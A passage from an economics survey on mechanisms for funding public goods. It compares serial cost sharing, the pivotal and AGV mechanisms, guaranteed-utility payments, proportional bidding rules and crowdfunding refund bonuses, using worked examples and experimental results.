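Carl could veto the lamp under a threshold rule because he would enjoy it whether or not he paid. If the group can keep him from using the good, he no longer needs a veto. Norman shows that exclusion changes the outcome for large groups. The planner announces a fixed fee, provides the good if enough people agree to pay the fee, and admits only those who agree. Telling the truth is a dominant strategy, and in a large group hardly any voluntary rule does better. If the town of 10,001 charges $9 for entry to the park, about 5,000 people pay, which brings in $45,000 against a cost of $40,004.

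The drawback is that shutting anyone out is wasteful, because letting in one more person costs nothing. Nobody loses in the park example, because the people who stay out don't want to come in. But if some residents valued the park at $5, the fee would keep them out and save nothing.

Setting a good fee requires some idea of what people will pay, and serial cost sharing, a rule due to Hervé Moulin, gets this from their reports. The rule starts by splitting the cost equally among everyone. Anyone whose report is below their share drops out, and the rest split the cost again, until everyone left accepts their share or nobody is left. Those who remain pay and use the good. The rule is strategy-proof because understating your value can only lose you a place you would have wanted, and overstating it can only get you one that costs more than it is worth to you. It also balances the budget exactly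 and never leaves anyone worse off.

Suppose the good costs 102 and three people value it at 90, 90 and 29. Equal shares would be 34, so the third person drops out and the other two pay 51 each. The group loses 29 by shutting that person out. If the values are instead 90, 45 and 29, the third person drops out at 34, the second drops out at 51, and the first won't pay 102 alone, so nobody gets the good even though it is worth 164 to the group.

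The loss is largest when the values are just below 102, 51 and 34. Each person narrowly declines to pay, and the group gives up a gain of almost 85. For *n* people, the largest loss is the cost times *H*ₙ − 1, so a group of 100 could lose up to 4.2 times the cost. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that no truthful rule that covers its costs and meets some mild conditions can have a smaller worst-case loss. It also notes that the loss has no such limit if the group can't exclude anyone. The paper adapts the rule to research groups that share telescope data over many rounds and pay with artificial credits, and the same number limits how far the result falls short in that setting.

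Gailmard and Palfrey (2005), in *An experimental comparison of collective choice procedures for excludable public goods*, tested serial cost sharing in the laboratory. Students in groups of three decided whether to buy a good that cost 102. Each student rolled a die to get a value of 29, 45 or 90 for the good, and saw only their own value. They could offer to pay nothing, up to a third of the cost, or up to half. In two other versions, they could bid any amount, and everyone used the good if the bids covered the cost. The group refunded any excess in proportion to the bids in one version and kept it in the other.

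Students made the honest choice about 85 percent of the time under serial cost sharing, whichever value they had. But the version with refunds, which isn't strategy-proof, produced better results.

| | Serial cost sharing | Bids with refunds | Bids without refunds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the possible gain captured | 68.4% | 83.6% | 69.1% |
| Efficient decisions | 52% | 65% | 47.5% |
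| Share captured with values 29, 45 and 90 | 19.1% | 59.5% | 40.0% |
| Share captured with values 45, 45 and 45 | 100% | 69.2% | 0% |

Serial cost sharing did badly when values differed, because everyone who uses the good has to pay the same amount. With values of 29, 45 and 90, honest choices never lead to a purchase, so all of the 19.1 percent came from students who overstated what they would pay. If everyone had been honest, serial cost sharing would have captured only about 61 percent of the possible gain overall. Under the bidding rules, a person with a value of 90 could make up for one with a value of 29.

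The values in this experiment were very uneven, which suits bidding, and the groups had only three people. Gailmard and Palfrey expect serial cost sharing to overtake bidding in large enough groups, where people have more reason to bid low.

### Capping the deficit

A government might want the efficient decision and voluntary participation, and accept that it will have to add money. *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026) studies how large a reserve it needs. In this paper, people decide whether to join after learning their own values, and the only participation requirement is that nobody expects to lose on average. The paper mainly covers markets with buyers and sellers, and shows that the same method applies to public goods.

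We return to the $100 gate, with values spread evenly from $0 to $100, and first require that nobody ever ends up worse off. Dora and Emil then each pay the part of the $100 that the other's value doesn't cover. If the gate is worth $100 to each, both pay nothing and the government pays the full $100. On average, the government pays about $17.

The method of Le and colleagues cuts the government's worst-case cost to $25 without raising the average. For the gate, it amounts to giving Dora and Emil $12.50 each for joining, then running the pivotal mechanism with a $50 share for each. The pivotal mechanism never needs outside money, so the government never pays more than the two gifts. Someone who doesn't want the gate at all pays an average of $12.50 in tax for stopping a purchase that the other person wanted, and so breaks even. The $25 cap holds whatever people report, even if the two lie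 together.

If people commit before they learn their own values, the government may not need a reserve. Le and colleagues prove that the government can avoid deficits entirely if the expected values add up to at least the cost. Dora and Emil each have an expected value of $50, which together just covers the cost. Even without the gifts, each expects to gain about $4 from the pivotal mechanism. A homeowners' association could work this way if its members agreed on a rule before anyone had proposed a project.

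A cap on the deficit can't be lower than the average deficit, which rises to nearly the whole cost in a large group because almost nobody is pivotal. If the town of 10,001 wanted to build its park whenever it was worth the cost, and let residents decide whether to join after they knew their values, it would have to set aside almost all of the $40,004.

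## Can a mechanism balance its budget and resist coalitions?

Under the pivotal mechanism, nobody gains by misreporting on their own, but two people who agree on what to report can get a project built at a third person's expense and pay no tax.

### How two people beat the pivotal mechanism

Fay, Gus and Hugo have net values of 1, 1 and −10 for a project. Their honest reports add up to −8, so the group doesn't build. If Fay and Gus each report 20 instead, the total is 30 and the group builds. Without Fay's report the total would still be 10, so she isn't pivotal and pays nothing. The same is true of Gus. Fay and Gus each gain 1, while Hugo loses 10.

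Fay wouldn't gain by doing this alone, because she would pay a tax of 9 for a project worth 1 to her. When both of them report more than 10, each lie removes the other's tax. They don't need to pay each other, and neither gains by breaking the agreement. Hugo could stop them only by claiming a loss of more than 40, and he would then pay a tax of 40.

Some lies are harder for a planner to spot than a report of 20 from someone who values the project at 1. *Coalition-Proof Full Efficient Implementation* (Safronov, 2018) describes a city that can build one free park, either near two neighbors or near a third resident. Each of the three values a nearby park at 8 or 20, with equal probability. If both neighbors value it at 8, the third resident should get it if they value it at 20, which happens half the time. If the neighbors both report 20 instead, they always get the park and pay nothing.

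Choosing a different strategy-proof rule doesn't solve the problem. Safronov cites Jacques Crémer's 1996 result that honesty generally can't be made a dominant strategy for coalitions, so the planner has to know how likely each value is. Deckelbaum and Micali (2016), in *Collusion, efficiency, and dominant strategies*, recall a similar proof by Green and Laffont for auctions of several units in which bidders report only their values. A 2012 auction design by Chen and Micali gets around that proof by letting bidders also name their partners. A partner's bid doesn't raise the price the winner pays, so colluding bidders have a reason to name each other.

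### Paying for expected effects

A planner who does know how likely each value is can at least balance the budget. Kenneth Arrow published a rule for this in 1979, as did Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet. Economists call it the AGV or expected-externality rule. Groves payments depend on how a person's report affects the others, given what the others reported. AGV payments depend on the effect the planner would expect before seeing the others' reports. If a person's report is expected to benefit the others, they pay that person the expected amount in equal shares. If it is expected to harm them, the person pays the amount and the others split it equally. Every payment goes from one participant to another, so the budget always balances.

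In *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism*, Csóka (2026) uses a three-person example to show the advantages of a newer rule over AGV. He helped to invent that rule, but the arithmetic is easy to check. Suppose that Fay, Gus and Hugo each have a net value of either −6 or 10 for a project, independently and with equal probability. The group should build if at least two of them have a value of 10. If everyone is honest, each gains 3 on average.

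Before anyone reports, Gus and Hugo together can expect 6. If Fay reports −6, the group builds only if Gus and Hugo both have a value of 10. That happens a quarter of the time and is worth 20 to them, so they can expect 5. If she reports 10, the group builds unless they both have a value of −6, and they can expect 7. Fay pays or receives the difference from 6, so she pays 1 if she reports −6 and receives 1 if she reports 10. The same rule applies to Gus and Hugo.

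Suppose Fay's value is −6. Reporting 10 would improve her payments by 2, but it would also get the project built whenever exactly one of the others reports 10. That happens half the time, and she loses 6 each time, or 3 on average, so she is better off being honest. But if she thinks that Gus and Hugo are each more than about 79 percent likely to report 10, her report will change the decision so seldom that she gains by lying. Because her best report depends on her beliefs, AGV is Bayesian truthful but not strategy-proof.

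### How two people beat AGV

Suppose that Fay's value is −6 and Gus's is 10, and that they tell each other their values. If both report 10, they are better off whatever Hugo reports.

| Fay and Gus's combined gain | Hugo reports −6 | Hugo reports 10 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both honest | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Fay also reports 10 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Fay loses 1 on average from the lie and Gus gains 4, so both come out ahead if he pays her between 1 and 4. Hugo loses 4 on average. If Fay and Gus do this whenever exactly one of them wants the project, their combined average gain, over all the values they might have, rises from 6 to 7.5, and Hugo's falls from 3 to 1. Csóka cites another case in which both liars gain even without a side payment.

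AGV can also go wrong when nobody makes an agreement. In another of Csóka's examples, three people, again called Fay, Gus and Hugo, choose between no investment, a small one and a big one.

| | Small investment | Big investment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fay, low or high value | 10 or 20 | 20 or 32 |
| Gus, low or high value | 0 | 5 or 10 |
| Hugo | −10 | −30 |

Low and high values are equally likely. Under AGV, reporting a high value instead of a low one costs Fay 15 and Gus 4, whatever the other reports. The group invests nothing if Fay reports a low value. If she reports a high one, it makes the small investment when Gus reports a low value and the big one when he reports a high value.

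If Fay's value is high, she gains by saying so whatever Gus does. Gus can work this out, so he knows she will report a high value at least half the time, which is enough to make him report a high value when he has one. Fay can then work out that Gus will report a high value at least half the time, so she has nothing to lose, and may gain, by claiming a high value even when hers is low. Once she always does so, Gus gains by always claiming a high value too.

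The group then always makes the big investment, even when it is worth only 25 to Fay and Gus and costs Hugo 30. The reasoning depends on ties, where two choices are equally good for the group. Csóka proves that if the best choice is always unique, this kind of reasoning can't rule out honesty.

Much of the compensation in this example goes to the wrong person. Together, Fay and Gus pay 19 more than they would if both reported low values, but Hugo gets only half of that. Gus receives 7.5 of Fay's 15, although her report did not harm him.

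With two people, there is no third person to share a payment, and AGV gives each honest person a guaranteed average. Csóka and Viczián (2026), in *Risk-minimizing GUE-implementations of truthful reporting in a Dynamic Social Choice Problem*, suggest this is one reason AGV's weakness may have gone unnoticed.

### Settling up in pairs

Suppose Fay's report raises Gus's expected payoff by 15 and lowers Hugo's by 5. The total effect on the others is 10, so Fay should receive 10. AGV's equal shares would collect 5 each from Gus and Hugo, even though her report has already lowered Hugo's expected payoff by 5. Csóka (2021), in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, proposes that Gus pay Fay 15 and Fay pay Hugo 5. Fay still receives 10 overall, so her incentives stay the same, but neither Gus nor Hugo gains or loses from her report.

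This is the idea behind the guaranteed-utility mechanism, which Csóka developed with Heng Liu, Alexander Rodivilov and Alexander Teytelboym. Safronov published the same payments for one-off decisions in 2018. The rule works like this:

1. The planner puts people in some order and works out what each can expect to gain before anyone reports.
2. Everyone reports at the same time, and the planner then processes the reports one by one in that order.
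3. After each report, the planner updates what everyone can expect, given the reports processed so far. Anyone else whose expected gain has gone up pays the increase to the person who made the report, and anyone whose expected gain has gone down receives the decrease from that person.
4. The group takes the decision with the largest total reported value.

Suppose that Fay, Gus and Hugo report −6, −6 and 10, and that the planner processes them in that order.

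| Report processed | Fay can expect | Gus can expect | Hugo can expect | Payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 3 | 3 | 3 | None |
| Fay, −6 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Fay pays 0.5 each to Gus and Hugo |
| Gus, −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fay pays Gus 1.5, and Gus pays Hugo 2.5 |
| Hugo, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The group doesn't build. In total, Fay paid 2.5, Gus paid 0.5, and Hugo received 3. Fay and Gus made the same report but paid different amounts because of the order. To treat them alike, the planner can average the payments over all six orders. The next table compares the averages with AGV's payments.

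| Reports | Decision | Payments received under AGV | Payments received under the guaranteed-utility mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −6, −6, −6 | Don't build | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| −6, −6, 10 | Don't build | −1, −1, +2 | −3, −3, +6 |
| −6, 10, 10 | Build | −2, +1, +1 | +2, −1, −1 |
| 10, 10, 10 | Build | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

### Why a coalition can't gain

Under this rule an honest person gains 3 on average, whatever the other two report. When someone else's report changes what Hugo can expect, he pays or receives exactly the difference, so he is no better or worse off. His own report may raise or lower what the others can expect, but if he is honest, these changes cancel out over his two possible values, so on average his report neither earns nor costs him anything.

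| Reports of the other two | Hugo's average gain under AGV | Hugo's average gain under the guaranteed-utility mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 and −6 | 5 | 3 |
| −6 and −6 | 1 | 3 |

This protects Hugo and also removes the reason to collude. The payments cancel out, so the three people's gains always add up to the net value of the decision. That value averages at most 9, when the group always decides correctly. Hugo's 3 is fixed, so Fay and Gus share whatever is left, and they lose if they push the group into a bad decision. Suppose again that Fay's value is −6 and Gus's is 10. If they are honest, together they gain 3 when Hugo reports −6 and 5 when he reports 10. If Fay also reports 10, those gains fall to 2 and 4.

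The balanced budget is an important part of the defense against coalitions. Csóka also constructs a strategy-proof version with Groves payments, which offers each honest person the same average gain of 3 but sometimes needs outside money. If all three people share what they know, they can exploit this version without changing any decision, by all reporting −6 when the group shouldn't build and 10 when it should. Their combined average gain rises from 9 to 15, and whoever covers the deficit pays the extra 6.

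*Guaranteed Payoff Equilibrium* gives a general definition of this kind of protection. In a guaranteed-utility equilibrium, each person can secure some amount whatever the others do, and these amounts add up to the largest total the group can reach. Here the amounts are 3, 3 and 3, and the largest total is 9. Nobody would settle for less than they can secure, so any other equilibrium must also give each person 3 on average and is therefore efficient. The pivotal mechanism lacks this property, because the reports of 20, 20 and −10 that cost Hugo 10 are also an equilibrium.

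Safronov shows that the processing order can also make it easier for people to work out that honesty is their best choice. Suppose that any misreport would reduce the group's total gain. The person whose report the planner processes last then does best by being honest, whatever the others have reported. The next-to-last person can foresee this and does best by being honest too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier person, back to the first.

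The protection requires larger payments. In the example, nobody receives more than 2 under AGV, but one person can receive 6 under the new rule. Csóka and Viczián compare the two rules in a case where three people decide who should get a calf. With the averaged payments, each person's final gain varies much less than under AGV, and the sum of the three variances falls from 0.145 to 0.032. But the variances of the payments rise from 0.161 to 0.265, so people would need more cash at hand.

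### Decisions that take several rounds

In some groups, people report several times as their plans and needs change, and only then does the group decide. Csóka and his coauthors designed their mechanism for such cases, where the extended version of AGV is especially easy to exploit.

Suppose a project will turn out to be worth either 1 or 4 to each of Fay and Gus, and will cost Hugo 6. The group should build only if it is worth 4 to both. Every month, Fay and Gus each report the probability that the project will be worth 4 to them. If Fay raises her probability, the group is more likely to build. Building leaves Gus and Hugo worse off by 2 in total, since Gus gains 4 and Hugo loses 6. Fay therefore pays 2 times the increase in her probability, times the probability that Gus reported last month. If she lowers her probability, she receives money at the same rate.

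Fay and Gus can repeatedly profit from this by both reporting 0 one month and 1 the next. Going up from 0 to 1 costs them nothing because the other's last report was 0. When they go back down, the other's last report was 1, so each receives 2. The other two people each pay half of that, so every cycle leaves Fay and Gus each 1 better off and Hugo 2 worse off. They don't need an agreement, because once Fay reports 0, Gus can see that raising his own probability next month will be free.

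The guaranteed-utility mechanism uses the average of the other person's old and new reports. Raising a report then costs as much as lowering it earns, so the trick makes no money. Csóka, Liu and colleagues write in *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism* that the guarantees still add up to the largest expected total when a decision takes many rounds, and that they hold even if people can see one another's true past values.

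### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers an average over the values a person might have, so it applies only before people learn their values. Once Hugo knows his value is −6, he expects to lose 2.5 even if everyone is honest, so he would stay out if he could do so without paying. If his value is 10, he expects to gain 8.5. He expects the same amounts under AGV.

Safronov assumes that nobody can quit after learning their value. He also considers rules that everyone would join even after learning their values. If values can vary smoothly and one of these rules is efficient, budget-balanced and Bayesian truthful, he shows that a coalition-proof one exists too. For large groups sharing a costly good, the Mailath–Postlewaite result makes it unlikely that any rule meets these conditions.

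The planner also needs to know the correct odds. If Hugo's value is nearly always −6 but the planner treats the two values as equally likely, Hugo can expect to lose about 2.5 each time instead of gaining 3. A town would have to know such odds for every resident, and it is hard to see where it would get them for a project it has never built.

People's values must also be independent, and nobody may learn the others' reports in advance. Suppose Fay's value is −6 and she learns that Gus and Hugo have both reported −6. Under the averaged payments, she can report 10 and collect 3 from each of them, and the group still doesn't build. Safronov notes that people may report publicly, one after another, if the planner processes the reports in the same order. But independence is a strong assumption for most public goods. If Gus wants a park at the end of the street, his next-door neighbor probably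 does too.

A mechanism is coalition-proof here if no group can raise its combined average gain by lying when everyone outside the group is honest, even if its members share all their information and pay one another. The test is demanding because it allows for more trust than real conspirators usually have, but it doesn't cover outsiders who make mistakes or a second group that lies at the same time.

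For instance, suppose Hugo always reports −6, perhaps because he misunderstood the rule. When Fay and Gus both have a value of −6, one of them can report 10. The group doesn't build, and the pair collects 3 from Hugo. Hugo loses the guarantee through his own carelessness, which also gives Fay and Gus a reason to lie.

### Doing without known odds

Csóka (2025), in *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms*, removes the assumption that the planner knows the odds of each person's possible values. People first report these odds for themselves, then learn their actual value and report that too. The planner applies the guaranteed-utility mechanism to the reported odds, with some extra fixed payments. A person who reports both honestly still has a guarantee that no coalition can take away, but it is lower than when the planner knows the odds.

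In his example, one of three people will get a single object. The first person's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 14, the second's is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 11, and the third's is always 8. The rule guarantees each person what they would get on average if the other two people's values had the same odds as their own, which is about 3.67, 3.17 and 2.67. These guarantees add up to 9.5, while giving the object to whoever values it most is worth about 9.94 on average. The planner can promise 96 percent of that gain without knowing anything in advance, and can hand out the rest as extra payments.

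These guarantees work for an object but not for a public good. Suppose that a project is certain to be worth 10 to Fay and −6 to Gus. If everyone were like Fay, the group would build and she would gain 10. If everyone were like Gus, it wouldn't build and he would lose nothing. The guarantees would total 10, but the project is worth only 4 to them together. The planner could safely promise people what they would get under a fixed default, such as always building. In the earlier example with values of −6 and 10, that would guarantee each person 2 instead of 3.

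Full efficiency is also no longer certain. Csóka says the guarantee implies only that people won't accept less than they could get by reporting honestly, not that they will report honestly. This sets a floor under the group's total gain. For an object that a group allocates repeatedly without money, he proves that the guarantees come to at least 87 percent of a benchmark for the best possible result if each person must receive the object a set number of times, and at least 78 percent without that requirement.

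### What has been tested

The case for the guaranteed-utility mechanism is still mathematical, and there seem to be no experiments in which people have used it. Most of the work on it comes from Csóka and his coauthors, including the comparisons with AGV and the pivotal mechanism. Those comparisons emphasize resistance to coalitions, where the guaranteed-utility mechanism does best, but they also include two advantages of the pivotal mechanism, which does not require known probabilities and makes honesty a dominant strategy. The main separate support comes from Safronov's proofs, which cover one-off decisions.

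The closest evidence comes from tests of AGV. In *Flip a coin or vote?* (Hoffmann and Renes, 2021), groups of three decided on projects, sometimes by AGV and sometimes by majority vote. In theory, AGV should have been more efficient every time. It was more efficient when one possible value was much larger than the rest, but majority voting did better when gains and losses were symmetric. When participants could choose the rule, those who knew that the project would hurt them mostly preferred an option that ruled it out, as Hugo would if he knew that his value was −6.

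## Is it better to ask for bids than for values?

In Gailmard and Palfrey's experiment, bidding with refunds did better than serial cost sharing, even though students bid well below their values. The median bid was 22 from students with a value of 29, 35 from those with 45, and 55 from those with 90. A designer can accept underbidding and look for a rule that works well despite it.

The difficulty with bids is that a person's best bid depends on what the others bid, so a bidding rule can have several equilibria. The students' rule had dozens, the best of which would have captured 95 percent of the possible gain. In the worst, everyone bids 6 or less and the group buys nothing.

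### Paying in proportion to a bid

In *Robust Mechanisms for the Financing of Public Goods*, Brooks and Du (2023) propose a rule that limits the damage in its worst equilibrium. The rule applies to goods that a group can buy in any amount up to some maximum, such as gravel for a lane.

1. Each person submits a bid, which can be any number from zero up. Bids are not in dollars.
2. The group adds up the bids and reads the total spending off a schedule that the planner published beforehand. Spending rises with the sum of the bids, but more and more slowly, until it reaches the maximum.
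3. Each person's share of the bill equals their share of the bids.

Payments always add up to the spending, and anyone can bid zero and pay nothing. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl can spend up to $100 on gravel, and the planner knows that each dollar spent is worth at least $5 to the three together. Brooks and Du's formula then gives this schedule.

| Sum of bids | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.26 or more |
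| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total spending | $33 | $56 | $84 | $96 | $100 |

If Ana bids 0.5 and the others bid 0.25 each, they spend $84 and Ana pays $42 of it. If she bids zero instead, she saves the $42, but the lane gets $27 less gravel. She gains only if a dollar of gravel is worth less than about $1.53 to her.

Brooks and Du suggest using the rule for a climate treaty, with tiers instead of a smooth schedule. For example, a first tier of 40 shares might cover half of the planned emission cuts and a second tier of 60 shares the other half. If China asks for 30 shares and the United States for 40, they use up the first tier and half of the second. Together they must make three-quarters of the planned cuts, with China making three-sevenths of that and the United States four-sevenths.

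### What the guarantee covers

The rule's welfare guarantee is the lowest total net value that the group can expect in any equilibrium, whatever people know about their own and one another's values. Unlike the guaranteed-utility mechanism, the rule doesn't require the planner to know how likely each value is, or people's values to be independent. One person may also know something relevant to what the good is worth to somebody else.

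The proof uses the fact that in equilibrium nobody expects to gain by bidding slightly more. Let *V* be the total value of a dollar of spending, *n* the number of people, *s* the sum of the bids and *E*(*s*) the spending as a fraction of the maximum. The group's net value is (*V* − 1)*E*(*s*). If we add up what each person would gain, per unit, by raising their own bid, we get (*V* − 1)*E*′(*s*) − (*n* − 1)*E*(*s*)/*s*. This second amount can't be positive on average in equilibrium, so the net value must be at least as large as the two amounts combined:

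(*V* − 1)(*E*(*s*) + *E*′(*s*)) − (*n* − 1)*E*(*s*)/*s*.

This expression depends only on the sum of the bids. Brooks and Du choose the schedule that keeps the expression constant until spending reaches the maximum, and that constant is the guarantee. The schedule is steep at first to give people the most reason to bid more when spending is low.

For the gravel, the guarantee is about $311 out of a possible $400, or 78 percent. If each dollar of gravel is worth $1.67 to each household and they all know it, then in one equilibrium each bids 0.28, they spend $78, and the group gets exactly the guaranteed amount. In another, Ana pays the whole $100, the others bid zero, and the group gets the full $400. The guaranteed percentage rises if the planner has underestimated the value. If a dollar of gravel is really worth $9 to the group, the same schedule guarantees 89 percent.

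Brooks and Du also prove that no rule with a balanced budget and voluntary participation can have a better guarantee. In the case they construct, everyone knows the total value is at its minimum but has only a rough signal of how it is divided among them, and no equilibrium of any such rule does noticeably better than 78 percent. The guarantee describes only the worst case, so a planner who knew more about the group might still find a better rule. Brooks and Du (2024) show in *On the Structure of Informationally Robust Optimal Mechanisms* that the method also works for auctions.

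The guarantee holds only if each dollar of spending is worth more than $1 to the average person, or more than $3 to a group of three households. The $300 lamp is worth $360 to the three households, or $1.20 per dollar, so it would fall far short even if the lane could buy part of a lamp. It helps if the planner knows that every household values the lamp at $84 or more, because the lane can then safely charge each of them that amount. But that leaves $48 to raise from $108 of remaining value, or $2.25 per dollar, which is still too little.

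Below this limit, free riding can make every voluntary rule with a balanced budget fail. If everyone thinks a dollar of spending is worth 40 cents to them, nobody will pay for the good alone, so everyone paying nothing is an equilibrium. Brooks and Du construct cases in which every equilibrium of every such rule yields almost nothing, although everyone knows the good is worth buying. They expect their rule to suit small groups with a lot at stake, such as a few countries negotiating a treaty.

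### Bids are a poor guide to values

The gravel rule doesn't reveal what the good is worth to anyone. Suppose that a dollar of gravel is worth $2.00 to Ana, $1.80 to Ben and $1.20 to Carl, and that all three know these values. In one equilibrium, Carl bids 0.68, Ben bids 0.17 and Ana bids zero, so Carl pays $62 of the $78 although he values the gravel least. Because Carl's bid is already most of the total, raising it hardly increases his share of the bill, so he has less reason than the others to bid low.

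Posing as several people doesn't help, because only the sum of the bids matters. Brooks and Du consider only people who act alone, but the payment formula shows how a pair could gain by colluding. Suppose a dollar of gravel is worth $1.67 to each household and each bids 0.28. If Ana and Ben agree to maximize their combined gain, they raise their bids to about 0.87 each, and spending rises from $78 to nearly $100. They gain about $20 each, and Carl gains $48 because he gets more gravel and his bill falls from $26 to $14.

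Ana and Ben could do even better by convincing Carl that neither of them will pay. Carl's best response would then be to buy all the gravel himself, which would leave him with $67 instead of $104 and give Ana and Ben $167 each.

### Pledges that count only if they reach the target

The people on the lane can't buy part of a lamp. Crowdfunding campaigns for projects like this usually collect pledges toward a target. If the pledges reach the target, everyone pays what they pledged, and otherwise nobody pays. Economists call this an assurance contract or a provision-point mechanism.

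The refund removes the risk of paying for nothing, but it doesn't get people to pledge. If Ben and Carl pledge nothing toward the $300 lamp, Ana would have to pledge the full $300 for something worth $180 to her, so she may as well pledge nothing too. Everyone pledging nothing is therefore an equilibrium. Any division of the $300 in which nobody pays more than the lamp is worth to them is also an equilibrium, and each household would prefer a division in which the others pay more.

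Offering pledgers a bonus if the campaign fails can remove the bad equilibria. Suppose the lamp is worth $150 to each of the three households, and the organizer asks each for a $100 pledge and promises $10 to everyone who pledged if the campaign fails. A household that pledges gains $50 if the other two pledge and $10 if they don't both pledge. Refusing gains it nothing in either case. Pledging is always the better choice, so the lane gets its lamp and the organizer never pays a bonus. The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed this design in 1998.

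When values differ, the bonus can be a percentage of each pledge. Cason and Zubrickas (2017) find in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* that the good is always provided in equilibrium if the total bonus is no larger than the good's net value. With a 20 percent bonus, anyone can earn more by pledging a little more as long as pledges for the lamp are short of $300. The households could agree to stop at $299 and collect $59.80, but they would gain $60 from the lamp itself. With a 30 percent bonus, they would do better to let the campaign fail and collect $89.70. An organizer who doesn't know the good's value can't be sure whether a bonus is small enough.

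In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) tested these bonuses on students in groups of ten. Each student had a private, randomly drawn value from 20 to 100 for each project. Students had two minutes to pledge towards a target of 300. They could see the running total and pledge as often as they liked, but couldn't withdraw a pledge. Two projects with different bonus rules were always open at once.

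| | No bonus | 20% bonus on all pledges | 20% bonus on pledges in the first minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projects funded | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall of failed campaigns | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average bonus paid per project | 0 | 21 | 13 |

Without a bonus, campaigns that started slowly usually failed by a wide margin. With a bonus on all pledges, many students waited until the last seconds, and some campaigns just missed the target. Restricting the bonus to the first minute led students to pledge earlier and cost less, though the difference in funding rates between the two bonuses could be due to chance. If the real cost was about 9 percent below the target, the early bonus paid for itself. Organizers earned 16.4 per project with it and 15.4 without any bonus.

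Every project in the experiment was worth at least 469, far more than the target, so the results don't show whether bonuses also help fund bad projects. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that bonuses can help donors tell good projects from bad ones, because an organizer with a strong project is less likely to have to pay the bonuses.

Pledges are a weak guide to values. A student whose value was a dollar higher pledged about 41 cents more, and the average pledge to a successful project was about 31, roughly half the average value. Someone who holds back alone can gain if the others make up the difference, but can also cause the project to fail. Fake identities help only when the bonus is a fixed amount. In one version, anyone who pledged at least 30 could earn a bonus of 6, so a person with 60 to pledge could have doubled the bonus by using two names.

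### Charging no more than a common price

People may also pledge too little because they fear paying more than the project needs. Li, Anderson and Swallow (2012), in *Uniform Price Mechanisms for Threshold Public Goods Provision*, propose two rules that reduce this risk. Under the price cap, everyone pays what they offered up to a common limit, which is just high enough to cover the cost. Under the uniform-price auction, everyone who offered at least a certain price pays that price, and the rest pay nothing. If the lane's households offered their full values for the lamp, they would pay the following amounts.

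| | Ana offers $180 | Ben offers $96 | Carl offers $84 | Total paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain pledges | $180 | $96 | $84 | $360 |
| Proportional refunds | $150 | $80 | $70 | $300 |
| Price cap | $120 | $96 | $84 | $300 |
| Uniform-price auction | – | – | – | No lamp |

The auction fails because a price of $100 would need three buyers and a price of $150 would need two, and only Ana offered at least $100. Under the cap, Ana pays $120 whether she offers $120 or $180, so she gains nothing by lowering her offer. Ben can gain by lowering his. If he offers $90, the lamp still goes ahead, he saves $6 and Ana pays $126. If Ben and Carl agree to offer $80 and $70, Ana pays $150.

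Li and colleagues tested the three rules on 226 students in groups of about nine. The students knew their own values but not the cost. When the cost was 60 percent of the group's expected value, groups funded 61 percent of projects under the price cap, 48 percent with proportional refunds and 43 percent with plain pledges. When the cost was 30 or 90 percent of that value, the three rules did about equally well.

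The auction drew the highest offers but funded the fewest projects. At the 60 percent cost, its offers came to 88 percent of the students' total value, compared with 58 percent under plain pledges. These offers were still inaccurate. Students with the lowest values offered slightly more than the project was worth to them, and those with the highest values offered about three-quarters of what it was worth to them. Under plain pledges, students offered 41 percent of their value when the cost was low and 58 percent when it was higher, so a planner can't find the values by multiplying the offers by a fixed factor.

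### Building part of the project

*Optimal Mechanism Design for Crowdfunding of Public Goods* (Cheng, Deng and Quan, 2025) describes a rule that takes bids and still makes honesty a dominant strategy. It applies to projects that a group can build in part, with benefits proportional to the part built. The planner first sets a cap on each person's bid. An honest person bids their value, or the cap if their value is higher, so the bids reveal values only up to the caps.

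With two people, the group builds nothing unless the bids add up to more than the full cost. Above that, the share it builds grows in proportion to the excess, and it completes the project only if both people bid their caps. Suppose a path costs 10, both caps are 8, and Dora and Emil value the path at 7 and 6. If they bid honestly, their bids exceed the cost by 3, half of the largest possible excess of 6, so the group builds half the path.

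Each charge depends on both bids, through the kind of formula that makes an auction truthful. If *s* is the largest possible excess, Dora pays (7² − (10 − 6)²)/2*s* = 2.75 and Emil pays (6² − (10 − 7)²)/2*s* = 2.25. Together they pay 5, exactly the cost of half the path, and each gains 0.75.

| | Part of the path built | Dora's gain | Emil's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both honest | 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
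| Dora bids 8, Emil honest | 2/3 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Both bid 8 | All | 2 | 1 |

Dora loses by exaggerating alone, but both gain if they exaggerate together. Their collusion leads to the efficient decision, since the whole path is worth 13 and costs 10. In larger groups, colluding to bid more doesn't hurt honest bystanders, because an honest person's gain can only rise when the others bid more. An agreement to bid less would hurt them. The rule assumes that the project harms nobody.

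For two people, Cheng and colleagues prove that their rule gives the highest expected spending of any truthful rule of this kind. They maximize spending, not total net value, and assume that the planner knows how likely each combination of values is, which the planner needs to know to choose good caps. If Dora and Emil's $100 gate could be built in part, and each valued it at anything from $0 to $100 with equal probability, average spending would be about $17 with caps of $100. Caps of $50 would raise this to $25 but would turn the rule into the all-or-nothing threshold rule that Kuzmics and Steg describe.

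## How does quadratic funding draw out preferences, and on what conditions?

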